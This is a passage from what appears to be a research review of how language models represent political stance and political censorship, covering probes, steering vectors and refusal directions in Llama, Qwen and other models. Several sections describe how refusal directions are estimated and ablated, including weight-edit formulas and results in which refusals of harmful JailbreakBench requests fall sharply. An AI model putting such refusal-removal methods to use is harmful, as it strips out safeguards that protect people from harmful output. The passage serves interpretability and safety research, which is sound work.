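Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used a similar method on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English, and the probe on the best attention head distinguished the two with 90% accuracy. They steered the 256 most accurate heads, a quarter of the total, using the difference between each head's average liberal and conservative activations rather than the probes' weights.

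Researchers measured the effect of steering with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places a respondent on an economic axis and a social one. In English, steering moved the model towards the intended side with all 11 wordings of the prompt. The same vectors, derived from English, also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, so the model seems to share at least part of its political representation across languages.

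The most accurate head was in layer 30 of 32, but a probe that predicts political slant well from a late layer may be of little use for steering. When Kim and colleagues steered only the last 11 layers of Llama 2, the correlation between steering strength and political slant was −0.02, compared with 0.54 for the earlier layers. The output may already be determined before the late layers.

### A partisan direction from tweets

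In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the political scientist Wendy Tam derived a partisan direction from what members of Congress write instead of how they vote, using 190,491 of their tweets from 2016 to 2023. When she asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct which party each tweet came from, it answered correctly 64.4% of the time. She then trained a probe at each layer on the activation at the tweet's last token.

Tam measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Chance is 0.5. The AUC was close to chance in the first layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14 and stayed above that in all later layers. At layer 18, it was 0.935 on tweets held out from training. The activations thus contain much more information about party than the model's direct answers do, though the many tweets with no partisan content lower the score for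 direct answers.

Tam intervened at layer 18 because the signal was stable there and enough layers remained for a change to affect the text. She gave the model 150 openings on disputed issues and either ablated the direction or added it to the activation at 15 to 30% of the activation's length. These are the four published examples about policy.

| Opening | Direction removed | Steered left | Steered right |
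|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | harm patient care | give everyone fair coverage | be a nightmare for taxpayers |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | help workers but cost some jobs | raise the pay of 41 million workers | cost the average family $1,200 a year |
| Repealing Obamacare would | cause a public health crisis | be reckless | raise costs for the sick |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | a disaster for democracy | a grave threat to democracy | a power grab by Trump, but constitutional |

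The first two examples follow the expected pattern. On Obamacare, the model opposed repeal in both steering directions, but steering changed who made the argument, from a Democratic senator to a group of medical associations. On the Supreme Court, the result was nearly the reverse of what was expected. Adding justices was mainly a Democratic proposal, but the model attacked it when steered left and defended its legality when steered right.

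Ablation was also inconsistent, as the model then gave a balanced answer on the minimum wage but a left-leaning one on Obamacare. Tam suggests that the model's lean may be spread across its weights, that the direction may capture only part of the model's partisanship, or that later layers may rebuild what the edit removes. She concludes that ablation weakens partisan content but doesn't guarantee neutrality.

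Steering also made the model invent quotations, such as an estimate of tax increases attributed to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, and an attack on court packing attributed to Barack Obama. The people quoted were real and usually suited the side Tam was steering towards, so the direction seems to carry information about who speaks for each party.

Tam tested some prompts with no obvious political content. When she asked where to move in the United States, steering the model left produced Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle, while steering it right produced cities such as Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa. She found no partisan effect on questions about which car to buy or how to power a home.

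These examples show that the direction can change political text, but not how reliably. Tam does not count how many of the 150 openings shifted as intended or compare the results with steering along random directions. The study covers only one model. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) later used the same direction to study alignment training.

### What a party label captures

A probe can predict party well without measuring ideology. In recent Congresses, almost every Democrat has had a lower DW-NOMINATE score than almost every Republican. Suppose that the two parties are equal in size and don't overlap, and that a probe gives every Democrat one score and every Republican another. Its rank correlation with DW-NOMINATE scores would be √3/2, or about 0.87. That matches the results of Kim and colleagues, but this probe could not tell a moderate from a radical in the same party. Their probes may do better,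 but the paper does not report correlations within each party, which would show whether they do.

The transfer to news outlets shows that the probes capture more than a list of politicians. It is weaker evidence that they capture ideology, because a model may simply associate Fox News with Republicans. Zhang (2026), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, applied the same kind of probe to official portraits of 550 members of Congress, using a model that processes images and text. The average score for each portrait correlated at 0.54 with the politician's voting record. A portrait contains no argument about policy, so the probe must have picked up on identity, party or appearance.

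A probe trained on tweets can use other shortcuts, because the parties write about different subjects and each member has favourite phrases and hashtags. Kim and colleagues kept the politicians they used for testing out of the training data. Tam does not report doing so, and if the same member's tweets appeared in both the training and test sets, the probe could have gained accuracy by recognising individual writers.

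Tam's sparse autoencoder gives some idea of what the direction contains. Of the ten features that contributed most to predicting party, five responded to recognisable partisan content. One was active on Republican attacks on the administration over tax collection, immigration and censorship, and another on Democratic tweets about voting rights. These features combine a topic with a position on it. Another of the ten responded to tone rather than ideology, since it was active almost equally on combative language from both parties.

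To separate topic from stance, researchers could test the probe on subjects left out of its training, as Frank did for political sensitivity, or on tweets by both parties about the same bill. Neither test would remove every difference in style, but a probe that passed both could not be relying on topic alone.

The direction may also represent the user's politics, as inferred by the model, rather than a stance of the model's own. Such a direction could still change the model's answers. Tam's probe learned to identify the author of a text, and she argues that the model uses the same information to infer a user's politics and reflect it back. Her experiments changed the activations directly, so they don't test whether a partisan user would get a different answer. Models do infer who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models described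 the likely source of partisan survey questions, and 94% of the descriptions named a researcher, pollster or similar figure.

### Is one left–right axis enough?

At layer 18, a difference-in-means direction separated the tweets with an AUC of 0.715, far below the probe's 0.935. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions, but it could also arise if partisanship occupied little more than one. For example, Republican and Democratic tweets might differ by 2 units on each of two independent features, one that reflects partisanship and has a standard deviation of 1, and another that varies mostly with topic and has a standard deviation of 5. If the values follow a bell curve, difference in means has an AUC of about 0.71 because it gives both features equal weight. A probe learns to give the noisy feature less weight and reaches about 0.93. Both figures are close to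 Tam's, even though the probe in this example relies almost entirely on the first feature.

The refusal direction is usually computed as a difference in means. Its cosine similarity with a partisan direction could vary a good deal depending on which of the two methods produced the partisan direction.

Other evidence on the number of axes is mixed. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) reports that texts on globalisation and the economy line up from left to centre to right along one main direction in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, although centrist texts also spread out at right angles to it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared how 42 models would vote on bills with the votes of 1,327 members of Congress. The models were moderate on the main partisan dimension, but most were more liberal than the typical Democrat on a second dimension related to civil rights and social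 justice, a difference that a single score would hide.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, divided politics into four dimensions:

- economic, from equality to markets
- diplomatic, from a global to a national outlook
- civil, from liberty to authority
- social, from progress to tradition

One study had GPT-4o write a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each of 970 news headlines, then estimated a separate vector for each political dimension in eight models. Linear probes had an average accuracy between 92 and 96% at the best layers of every model. These probes stayed accurate on questionnaire items and other text unlike the training data, while a probe trained on a single left–right axis became less accurate. GPT-4o wrote all the training statements, so part of the accuracy may come from the way it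 imitates each side.

In layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the vector for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a correlation of 0.85 with the vector for civil authority, a right-wing position. By layer 28, the correlation was −0.17. The researchers conclude that the model separates the two positions only in later layers. The 0.85 figure may be unreliable, because the method finds the line along which the activations vary most but doesn't determine which end is left and which is right. The researchers use labelled examples to decide, which is error-prone in early layers, where the two sides still overlap heavily.

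Steering is a more direct test, because if ideology is a single axis, moving a model along it should affect every political task. Zhang steered three models along directions trained on DW-NOMINATE and tested them on different tasks. In the first, the models labelled 240 political statements as liberal, neutral or conservative. Steering Llama 2 to the left made it label more of them conservative, as if the point it treated as neutral had moved. The same steering mostly had the opposite effect on Llama 3.1, which labelled more of them liberal.

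In the second task, the models predicted whether a liberal or conservative voter would choose Joe Biden or Donald Trump. At every steering strength, all the models predicted that the liberal would choose Biden. Predictions for the conservative changed only weakly and erratically, and in Llama 2, steering rightward made a vote for Biden more likely. The prompt's description of the voter may have been too strong for steering to override. In an earlier paper with the same title, Zhang (2025) took the difference between tasks as evidence that models represent ideology in several partly separate structures. The later paper also argues for one shared direction that links politicians, parties and ideology. Both claims could be true if the shared direction is only one of several things that determine the predicted vote.

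### When sentiment passes for stance

Praise for a policy usually signals support for it, so a change in sentiment can look like a change in politics. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) estimated how much a news article's sentiment towards its topic affects the ideology readers assign to it. Language models without task-specific training regularly showed a larger effect than expert human annotators. Further training often brought the effect closer to the human level.

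This is a concern for any study that uses a model as its judge. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the essays, and its ratings on 21 of them agreed closely with those of a politically balanced group of ten annotators. This agreement makes a gross error unlikely, but GPT-4o and the annotators could both have responded partly to sentiment.

In Tam's four policy examples, every completion steered to the right opens with criticism. Three of the proposals were Democratic, so a conservative would be expected to criticise them. The fourth was the repeal of Obamacare, which Republicans wanted, and the model criticised that too. A direction that mostly added negativity would produce the same four results. But when the model was asked about the American Dream, steering left produced the more negative completion, which described the brutal treatment of people of colour, while steering right produced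 a discussion of a book about liberty. Sentiment alone can't explain both sets of results, and there are too few examples to measure how much it contributes.

Paired proposals can separate the two effects. Suppose that an edit moves a model to the right by p and makes it more positive about everything by s. Its support for each kind of proposal then changes as follows:

change for a right-wing proposal = s + p

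change for a left-wing proposal = s − p

Half the difference between the two changes is p, and half their sum is s. Ko's paired statements about Taiwan cancel out acquiescence in the same way. Researchers could also remove the sentiment direction from the partisan one before steering and check whether the political effect remains. None of these steering studies reports doing so.

### When steering produces no answer

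Political steering can also affect whether a model answers at all. Gurgurov and colleagues counted replies to the Political Compass Test that were irrelevant or refused to choose an option. At the strength they used for their main results, the average counts were:

| Language | Before steering | Steered conservative | Steered liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
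| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

The measured shift in Turkish and Romanian therefore depends partly on which questions the model still answered. The counts combine refusals with other unusable replies, so they don't prove that steering increased refusal. Steering may instead have damaged the model generally, although that would not obviously explain why Turkish answers became unusable when the model was steered one way and Romanian answers mainly when it was steered the other way.

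Hu and colleagues observed something similar inside Mistral-7B. They asked it whether taxing the rich to provide for the poor would have a positive or negative social impact, and used each layer's activations to see which word the model was closest to producing. Steering the model rightward made "negative" the leading word, as intended, but in the last two layers the start of "subjective" replaced it. This can lead the model to reply that the question is subjective and that it can't answer. In Llama3-8B, steering against a statement's political leaning made the word "neutral" more likely.

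The steering had therefore changed the stance in the earlier layers, but something later in the network kept it out of the reply. Hu and colleagues give individual examples of this but don't report how often it happens. They also didn't measure the refusal direction, so it is unclear whether these evasive replies depend on the mechanism that makes a model decline harmful requests.

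## Do political censorship and safety refusal use the same direction?

When political steering makes a model evasive, the evasion may or may not come from the mechanism that makes it decline harmful requests. Political and safety refusals are easier to compare in Chinese open-weight models, because several of them openly decline political questions too. Frank compared the political-sensitivity direction with a refusal direction, which Frank calls a safety direction, and found that the two were almost perpendicular in four of five models. The behaviours may still overlap more than that angle suggests. Removing the safety direction from Qwen3-8B seems to have reduced its political refusals too, and when other researchers steered models away from political refusals, most of their attempts also weakened refusals of harmful requests.

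### What the probes detect

Frank's main set contains 24 prompts on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party treats as sensitive: Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Hong Kong, COVID-19, and Xi Jinping and the Party. Each prompt has a control that asks for a similar factual answer on an unrelated topic. A second set has 32 prompts on eight topics, worded at four levels of hostility from neutral to provocative. Each is paired with a similarly structured prompt about events outside China. For example, prompts about Tiananmen are paired with prompts about the 1970 Kent State shootings.

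The probes' perfect scores on the main set meant little, since shuffled labels gave the same result. A straight line can split three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, unless the points lie in a row, but it can't do this for four. More generally, a flat boundary in d dimensions can split up to d + 1 points into any two groups, unless the points are unusually aligned. Frank had far fewer prompts than dimensions, so a probe could fit any labelling perfectly.

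Testing the probe on prompts it hasn't seen removes this advantage. Probes trained on shuffled labels then fell to about 50%, which is chance, while probes trained on the true labels scored between 73 and 100% across eight models. The accuracy of at least 94% on held-back topics is slightly inflated, because Frank chose the best layer after seeing the scores. Accuracy averaged over a band of middle and later layers, fixed in advance, was 79% in GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and 83% in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. It fell by less than 6 points in most of the other models. Each topic also has few prompts, so DeepSeek-R1-7B's score of 75% on Xinjiang probably means two mistakes in eight prompts.

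All six topics concern China, so a probe that only recognised China could still score well on new topics if most of the controls were about somewhere else. Frank's second set has this problem throughout. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) makes a stricter comparison between 150 politically sensitive prompts, drawn from a collection that covers many countries, and 150 harmful prompts about non-political taboos. China and harmfulness can't easily explain a difference between those two groups.

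### The angle between the two directions

Frank calculated both directions as differences in means. The political one came from the 24 pairs in the main set, and the safety one from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on subjects such as fraud, drugs and cybercrime. Their cosine similarities were as follows:

| Layers | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4-9B | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Phi-4-mini | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
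| 4–6 | 0.02 | 0.93 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| 8–12 | 0.04 | 0.84 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 15–18 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 20–24 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 26–30 | 0.06 | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 32–36 | – | −0.06 | – | – | −0.02 |

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016 (1/√4096). Qwen3-8B's cosine of 0.06 is nearly four times as large, but real activations vary much more along some dimensions than others, which raises the level expected by chance. When Frank resampled the prompts 1,000 times, the 95% interval for Qwen3-8B at layer 18 ran from −0.07 to 0.11. The data are therefore consistent with little or no overlap, but not with a large overlap.

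These cosines are much lower than the median of 0.57 that Joad and colleagues found between 11 kinds of refusal. Part of the gap comes from the method, because Joad's team used the same pool of harmless prompts for most of their directions, whereas Frank used separate controls for politics and safety.

Noisy estimates can also make related directions look unrelated. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and have no preferred direction, then roughly:

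measured cosine ≈ true cosine × a × b

Here a is the cosine between the estimated political direction and the true one, and b is the same for safety. Frank's resampling gives a rough idea of a. In Qwen3-8B, political directions from resampled prompts had a cosine above 0.95 with the original from layer 12 onward, so noise in that estimate could hide very little overlap with safety. In Phi-4-mini, the cosine was between 0.58 and 0.83. If both a and b were as low as 0.58, a true cosine of 0.5 between the political and safety directions would appear as 0.17, far above the 0.03 that Frank measured, but a true cosine of 0.1 would appear as 0.03. Noise could therefore hide a slight overlap in Phi-4-mini, but not a strong one.

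Errors don't always push cosines towards zero, however. Frank's first safety direction came from only eight pairs of prompts, and it gave badly misleading results in three models:

- In Yi-1.5-9B, the cosine was 0.83 with eight pairs and 0.06 with 120.
- In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.45 with eight pairs and never exceeded 0.06 with 120.
- In layer 6 of GLM-4-9B, it was −0.11 with eight pairs and 0.93 with 120.

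Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for comparing directions, but the number of pairs may not be the whole problem. When Frank drew random sets of eight pairs from the larger collection, the interval for Yi's cosine was 0.10 wide, far too narrow to include both 0.06 and 0.83. The original eight pairs probably differed in content from the larger collection, so adding more pairs of the same kind might not have corrected the estimate.

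In GLM-4-9B, the cosine between the political and safety directions depends heavily on which political prompts are used. The cosine of 0.93 at layer 6 came from the main set. With political prompts from the second set and the same safety prompts, the cosine was 0.16 (95% interval −0.16 to 0.30). Frank suggests that GLM-4-9B may reuse its harm detection for a few narrow political topics. The political direction was also less stable in this model than in Qwen3-8B, so neither cosine is very reliable. Any real overlap could still affect edits, because Frank's edits worked best between layers 10 and 18, where GLM-4-9B's cosine on the main set fell from 0.84 to 0.51.

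A low cosine is also weak evidence about censorship itself. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B often give Chinese-language political answers that follow the Party's line, while Yi-1.5-9B detects the same topics but hardly ever refuses questions about them. The political and safety-refusal directions are nearly perpendicular in all three models. Since this is true even of Yi, which has almost no political refusals, the angle can't show that a model separates censorship from safety refusal.

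Frank compared the model's representation of a sensitive topic with its representation of harmful requests, rather than comparing two kinds of refusal. A closer comparison would use a political refusal direction, estimated from political questions that a model declines and similar ones that it answers.

### What happened when Frank removed each direction

Frank edited activations with a version of directional ablation that has an adjustable strength:

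h′ = h − α(h·v̂)v̂

Setting α = 1 removes the component along v̂ exactly. Frank's main experiment on Qwen3-8B used values of 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20. At α = 2, the component keeps its size but changes sign, and at α = 8 it has the opposite sign and seven times its original size. Frank calls the procedure ablation, but at these strengths it pushes activations well past zero, towards the side of the control prompts.

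In GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini, none of the answers given after the political edit substituted a wrong historical event. Frank concludes that once the political direction is gone, these models simply answer the question. Human ratings of 32 answers in each condition, pooled across the models, give weaker support:

| Rating | No edit | Political direction ablated | Safety direction ablated |
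|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly accurate | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive in line with the Party | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Fabricated or incoherent | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The models gave 15 accurate answers before any edit and 17 after the political edit, a difference well within chance. The number of answers that were at least partly accurate rose from 20 to 24 with the political edit and to 25 with the safety edit. The models already answered most of these questions before the edits, so there was little censorship to remove, and the test can't show that the political direction was the better one to edit.

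The results for Qwen3-8B were much more dramatic. Frank combined answers from several strengths, 96 for the political direction and 48 for the safety direction:

| Answer | Political direction ablated | Safety direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Generic text that loses the topic | 14% | 2% |
| Incoherent | 19% | 15% |
| Refusal | 0% | 35% |
| Evasive in line with the Party | 1% | 23% |
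| Partly accurate | 0% | 13% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

After the political edit, Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but began getting history wrong. It described Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and Waterloo instead of the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which Mao briefly invited criticism of the Party. Frank says that 72% of answers contained a wrong event or date, but that figure seems to include generic answers, and wrong events and dates alone account for 59%.

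Frank's explanation is that this model stores facts about an event along the same direction as the signal to censor it, so removing one damages the other. The prompts suggest another explanation, which is that the direction may partly separate Chinese topics from foreign ones. Pushing activations hard towards the controls should then make the model write about foreign history, which would explain Pearl Harbor and Waterloo. Excessive strength can't be the only cause, because the safety edit produced no wrong events. Repeating the experiment with α = 1, or with controls about uncontroversial events in China, would help distinguish the two explanations.

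The errors are unlikely to come from missing knowledge. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests censored Chinese models on 90 questions with known answers and finds that some responses contain facts the models usually withhold.

The safety edit bears more directly on whether the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism. Frank writes that the edit removed political censorship from Qwen3-8B even though the political and safety directions were nearly perpendicular. The table shows a smaller effect, since the edited model still refused or evaded 58% of the time and never gave a fully accurate answer. But the experiment drew heavily on Tiananmen prompts, which the unedited model refused almost every time, so a refusal rate of 35% would be a large drop, even though the edit used a direction estimated without any political prompts. We would expect this partial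 effect if political and safety refusals share some of their mechanism.

### Controls and a missing test

As controls, Frank ablated directions for sentiment and formality, along with a random direction, at six layers in each of five models. No control direction consistently reduced political refusals.

The comparison is informative mainly for Qwen3-8B, which refused 17 of 72 prompts before the edits. The largest change any control made to that count was two. The other four models refused between two and six of 48 prompts before the edits, so their counts could not fall much. In DeepSeek-R1-7B, which initially refused only two prompts, the largest control effect was also two prompts. In Phi-4-mini, ablating sentiment at one layer raised the number of refusals from three to seven.

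The size of the political effect depends on how the direction was estimated. A direction estimated from Tiananmen prompts alone reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals on that topic from about 100% to zero. A direction estimated from all eight topics in the second set reduced refusals across a broad range of prompts by only about 4 percentage points, from 23.6%, or roughly three prompts out of 72. This is barely more than the two prompts that a control direction could change.

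Some of the Tiananmen prompts used to choose the strength of the edit also appeared in the test. Frank ran a replication without that overlap, and the edited model refused almost nothing. But the unedited model had refused none of the ten test prompts in the replication either, so it could not show a reduction in refusals.

Later results suggest that Qwen3-8B may have no general political refusal for an edit to remove. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, gave it 120 political prompts in 15 categories. The model refused nine, including all eight about Tiananmen. Subtracting increasing amounts of the political-sensitivity direction lowered its refusals on Tiananmen from 100% to zero. This is good evidence that the direction can control refusal on one topic, but it doesn't show whether refusals on Taiwan or Xinjiang would respond the same way.

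The experiments also did not test whether the models still refused harmful requests after the political direction was edited, which is the most important measurement for causal separability. Frank writes that the edit "does not disrupt safety behavior", but bases this on the cosine similarity between the directions and on answers to political prompts. Cosine similarity predicts side effects poorly, so the edit's effect on safety remains unknown.

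*How Alignment Routes* also suggests how perpendicular directions could lead to the same refusal. Frank looked for the attention heads that turn a detected topic into a refusal. In Qwen3-8B, one head in layer 17 attends to the sensitive word, and heads in later layers strengthen a signal that makes refusal more likely. Disabling the layer-17 head weakened the contribution of five of the six later heads that Frank tested.

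Frank found the same sequence for harmful requests in Phi-4-mini and in Google's Gemma-2-2B. No single head controlled refusal in Phi-4-mini. Before the intervention, the model refused all 33 harmful requests in the human-rated sample. Disabling its first head reduced that to 32, while disabling ten heads across several layers reduced it to 8. The political and safety tests used different models, so they don't show whether one model uses the same later heads for both. If one does, political and harmful prompts could take separate routes to a shared refusal mechanism.

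### Political refusals that skip the reasoning

Reasoning models provide behavioural evidence that the two kinds of refusal begin differently. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, first estimated a refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts in eight ordinary chat models. Steering against it reduced the average probability of refusal on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, from 0.66–0.97 to 0.02–0.16, depending on the model.

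They then studied three Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to reason on the outputs of its larger R1 model. Sometimes these models close the reasoning section immediately and leave it empty. Cyberey and Evans call this thought suppression. They counted how often it occurred on 513 harmful prompts and 1,455 prompts likely to offend the Chinese government. Their counts also give the share of refusals that came without any reasoning:

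| Model size | Harmful prompts refused | Of these, without reasoning | Political prompts refused | Of these, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 7% | 15% | 25% | 99% |
| 7 billion | 23% | 19% | 32% | 97% |
| 32 billion | 26% | 10% | 44% | 95% |

These models usually generated reasoning before refusing a harmful request. For example, when asked to describe medieval torture in graphic detail, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote about its guidelines and why someone might want the description, then declined. Its refusals of political questions were almost always a stock apology with no reasoning beforehand. This difference would be unlikely if both kinds of prompt triggered a single mechanism in the same way.

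The pattern doesn't show where in the model the difference lies. DeepSeek may have trained the model to refuse political questions using examples with empty reasoning sections, which would have taught it a different format as well as a different trigger. The model could still use the same refusal direction once it starts its reply.

Thought suppression is also broader than refusal. Between 33 and 44% of answers to political prompts skipped the reasoning without refusing, and these answers often read like government statements. Outright refusals were common on historical events and criticism of leaders, while official-sounding answers were more common on sovereignty, including Taiwan and Tibet. Harmful prompts could also produce official-sounding answers without reasoning. When asked how to use brainwashing to change a person's beliefs, the 7-billion-parameter model skipped its reasoning and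 praised core socialist values.

To control this behaviour, Cyberey and Evans estimated a separate direction. Just after the marker that opens the reasoning section, one kind of line break leads into reasoning and another ends it. They weighted each prompt's activations by the difference between the model's next-token probabilities for these two line breaks. Steering the 7-billion-parameter model against the resulting direction made it more likely to reason.

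In their examples, the steered model often discussed the topic. It had refused to say what happened in China on 4 June 1989. After steering, it described a violent crackdown, though it wrongly said the protests began that day. It also went from insisting that Taiwan belongs to China to listing arguments for independence. Steering didn't always remove the refusal. When a user asked for code words to mock Xi Jinping, the steered model reasoned about the request but still declined, and only stronger steering changed its response further. This suggests that skipping the reasoning and refusing are at least partly separate steps.

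These are individual examples, so they don't show how often steering works. Cyberey and Evans also don't report the angle between the thought-suppression direction and the refusal direction, or whether steering against thought suppression makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests.

### Removing political refusals and keeping the others

*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) measured both political censorship and safety refusal after a political edit, a test Frank did not run. It used the harmful requests in JailbreakBench and 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics. The main model was an 80-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model.

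They defined refusal much more broadly than Frank did. In addition to explicit refusals, their automated judge counted deflection, omission and answers that repeated the government's position. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that deflection makes up 23% of answers to Chinese-language political prompts, compared with 2% in English. Counting only explicit refusals would therefore miss much of the censorship. But with this broader definition, a lower score could mean that the model answers more questions, that its answers follow the government less closely, or both.

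The researchers estimated their steering direction from political prompts that triggered refusals and ordinary prompts that didn't. The simplest version was a difference in means. The most elaborate gave more weight to clear-cut refusals and less weight to dimensions along which ordinary prompts already vary a great deal. They also tried two sets of training prompts, one limited to questions about China and a larger one that added mathematics, programming and general conversation. These are some of the results:

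| Model and edit | Political prompts refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion, no edit | 92% | 99% |
| 80 billion, difference in means, prompts about China | 33% | 81% |
| 80 billion, difference in means, larger set | 59% | 92% |
| 80 billion, most elaborate method, larger set | 24% | 99% |
| 4 billion, reasoning, no edit | 81% | 98% |
| 4 billion, reasoning, most elaborate method, larger set | 35% | 78% |
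| 4 billion, no reasoning, no edit | 89% | 99% |
| 4 billion, no reasoning, most elaborate method, larger set | 33% | 55% |

The most elaborate method, trained on the larger set, removed about three-quarters of the political refusals and left refusals of harmful requests unchanged. This is almost exactly what causal separability requires when the intervention targets political refusal. The main measured side effect was a drop from 77% to 68% on an engineering exam.

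This was the best of eight combinations of method and training prompts for the 80-billion-parameter model. With the other seven, refusals of harmful requests fell by 7 to 18 points. Only one of the eight directions therefore separated the model's political refusals from its safety refusals, although all eight targeted the same political behaviour. A developer who tried only difference in means could easily have concluded that the two kinds of refusal were inseparable.

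García-Ferrero and colleagues think that larger models can represent different kinds of refusal separately, while smaller ones compress them together. Their results fit that idea, but the large model they tested also differs from the small ones in having a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. The automatic search for settings also chose a gentle push across 16 layers in the large model and stronger pushes in two or four layers of the small ones. A gentler push might have preserved more of the small models' safety.

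The two studies measured different directions, which may explain why the small models showed losses even though Frank found near-zero cosines in Qwen3-8B, a model only twice their size. Frank contrasted sensitive topics with ordinary ones, while García-Ferrero and colleagues contrasted prompts that the model refused with prompts that it answered. The refused-versus-answered direction is more likely to include a general decision to refuse, which political and harmful prompts could share even if the model detects the two topics separately. A shared decision would also explain why Frank's safety edit seems to have reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals on Tiananmen.

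García-Ferrero and colleagues also reversed the sign of their best direction to make the 80-billion-parameter model refuse more. They tested it on political questions from around the world, such as whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing. Refusals rose from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on general prompts, and to 72% with a modest effect. The direction came from questions about Chinese politics but also affected questions about other countries' politics, so it isn't specific to topics that Beijing censors. Pushing the refusal rate towards 100% made the model refuse most general prompts too, so at high strength the direction isn't specific to politics either.

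## Does removing refusal change a model's political stance?

A model that no longer refuses political questions can still give one-sided answers. In October 2026, Ko compared two open-weight models with refusal-ablated versions of the same models. Removing refusal made the model from the US company NVIDIA more likely to say yes but hardly changed its stance on Taiwan. The answers of the other model, Alibaba's Qwen, moved well away from Beijing's position, but it still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China (PRC). No published study appears to make this comparison on a left–right scale, so the direct evidence concerns Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

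### The models and the questions

The two models are NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, which has 74 billion parameters and uses 9 billion of them for each token, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Ko ran both in heavily compressed versions, with most weights stored in about 2 bits each, and paired each model with a refusal-ablated version that others had made.

The two edits work differently. Qwen's changes the matrices that write to the residual stream, like the weight edit by Arditi and colleagues. Bolt's changes matrices that read from it:

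W′ = W − λ(Wr̂)r̂ᵀ

With λ = 1, the output of an edited matrix does not depend on an activation's component along the refusal direction r̂, although other layers can still write that component. Ko compared the original and edited files tensor by tensor (a tensor is a block of weights). The files differed in 100 tensors for Bolt and 144 for Qwen, all in matrices the makers said they had edited.

The test used 22 pairs of opposed statements. Sixteen pairs were about Taiwan's sovereignty, three were about 1989, and three were controls about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. Each pair appeared in English, in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan, and in the Simplified characters used in mainland China. A program converted the Traditional text to Simplified one character at a time, so the two Chinese versions have the same wording.

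Ko asked for a yes or no to each statement, phrasing the request three ways. Bolt's software reports the probability of each answer. Qwen's doesn't, so Ko drew 20 answers to each prompt and counted the yeses and nos. The two methods agreed closely on Bolt, with a correlation of 0.98.

### Calculating Index S

For each pair of statements, the score d is the probability that the model says yes to the Taiwanese statement minus the probability that it says yes to the Beijing one. Index S is the average of d over many pairs. A model that always affirms the Taiwanese statement and rejects the Beijing one scores +1, and a model that does the opposite scores −1. A score of zero means that the model doesn't distinguish between the two sides.

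For example, one pair asks whether the Chinese army fired on civilians in Beijing on 4 June 1989. In Traditional Chinese, the original Qwen said yes to this with probability 0.57 and to its denial with probability 0.58:

d = 0.57 − 0.58 = −0.01

Over the 19 pairs on sovereignty and 1989, the original Qwen's average probability of answering yes was 0.55 for Taiwanese statements and 0.59 for Beijing ones. Index S, the first average minus the second, was −0.05 when calculated from the unrounded averages. After the edit, the averages were 0.58 and 0.33, so the index rose to +0.25.

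These are the results for both models, with the original version before each arrow and the refusal-ablated version after it:

| Model and script | Yes to Taiwanese statements | Yes to Beijing statements | Index S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, Traditional | 0.62 → 0.71 | 0.09 → 0.12 | +0.54 → +0.59 |
| Bolt, Simplified | 0.38 → 0.48 | 0.31 → 0.35 | +0.07 → +0.14 |
| Bolt, English | 0.63 → 0.73 | 0.08 → 0.12 | +0.55 → +0.60 |
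| Qwen, Traditional | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.59 → 0.33 | −0.05 → +0.25 |
| Qwen, Simplified | 0.39 → 0.47 | 0.69 → 0.53 | −0.31 → −0.06 |
| Qwen, English | 0.38 → 0.61 | 0.50 → 0.34 | −0.11 → +0.27 |

### Bolt became more agreeable

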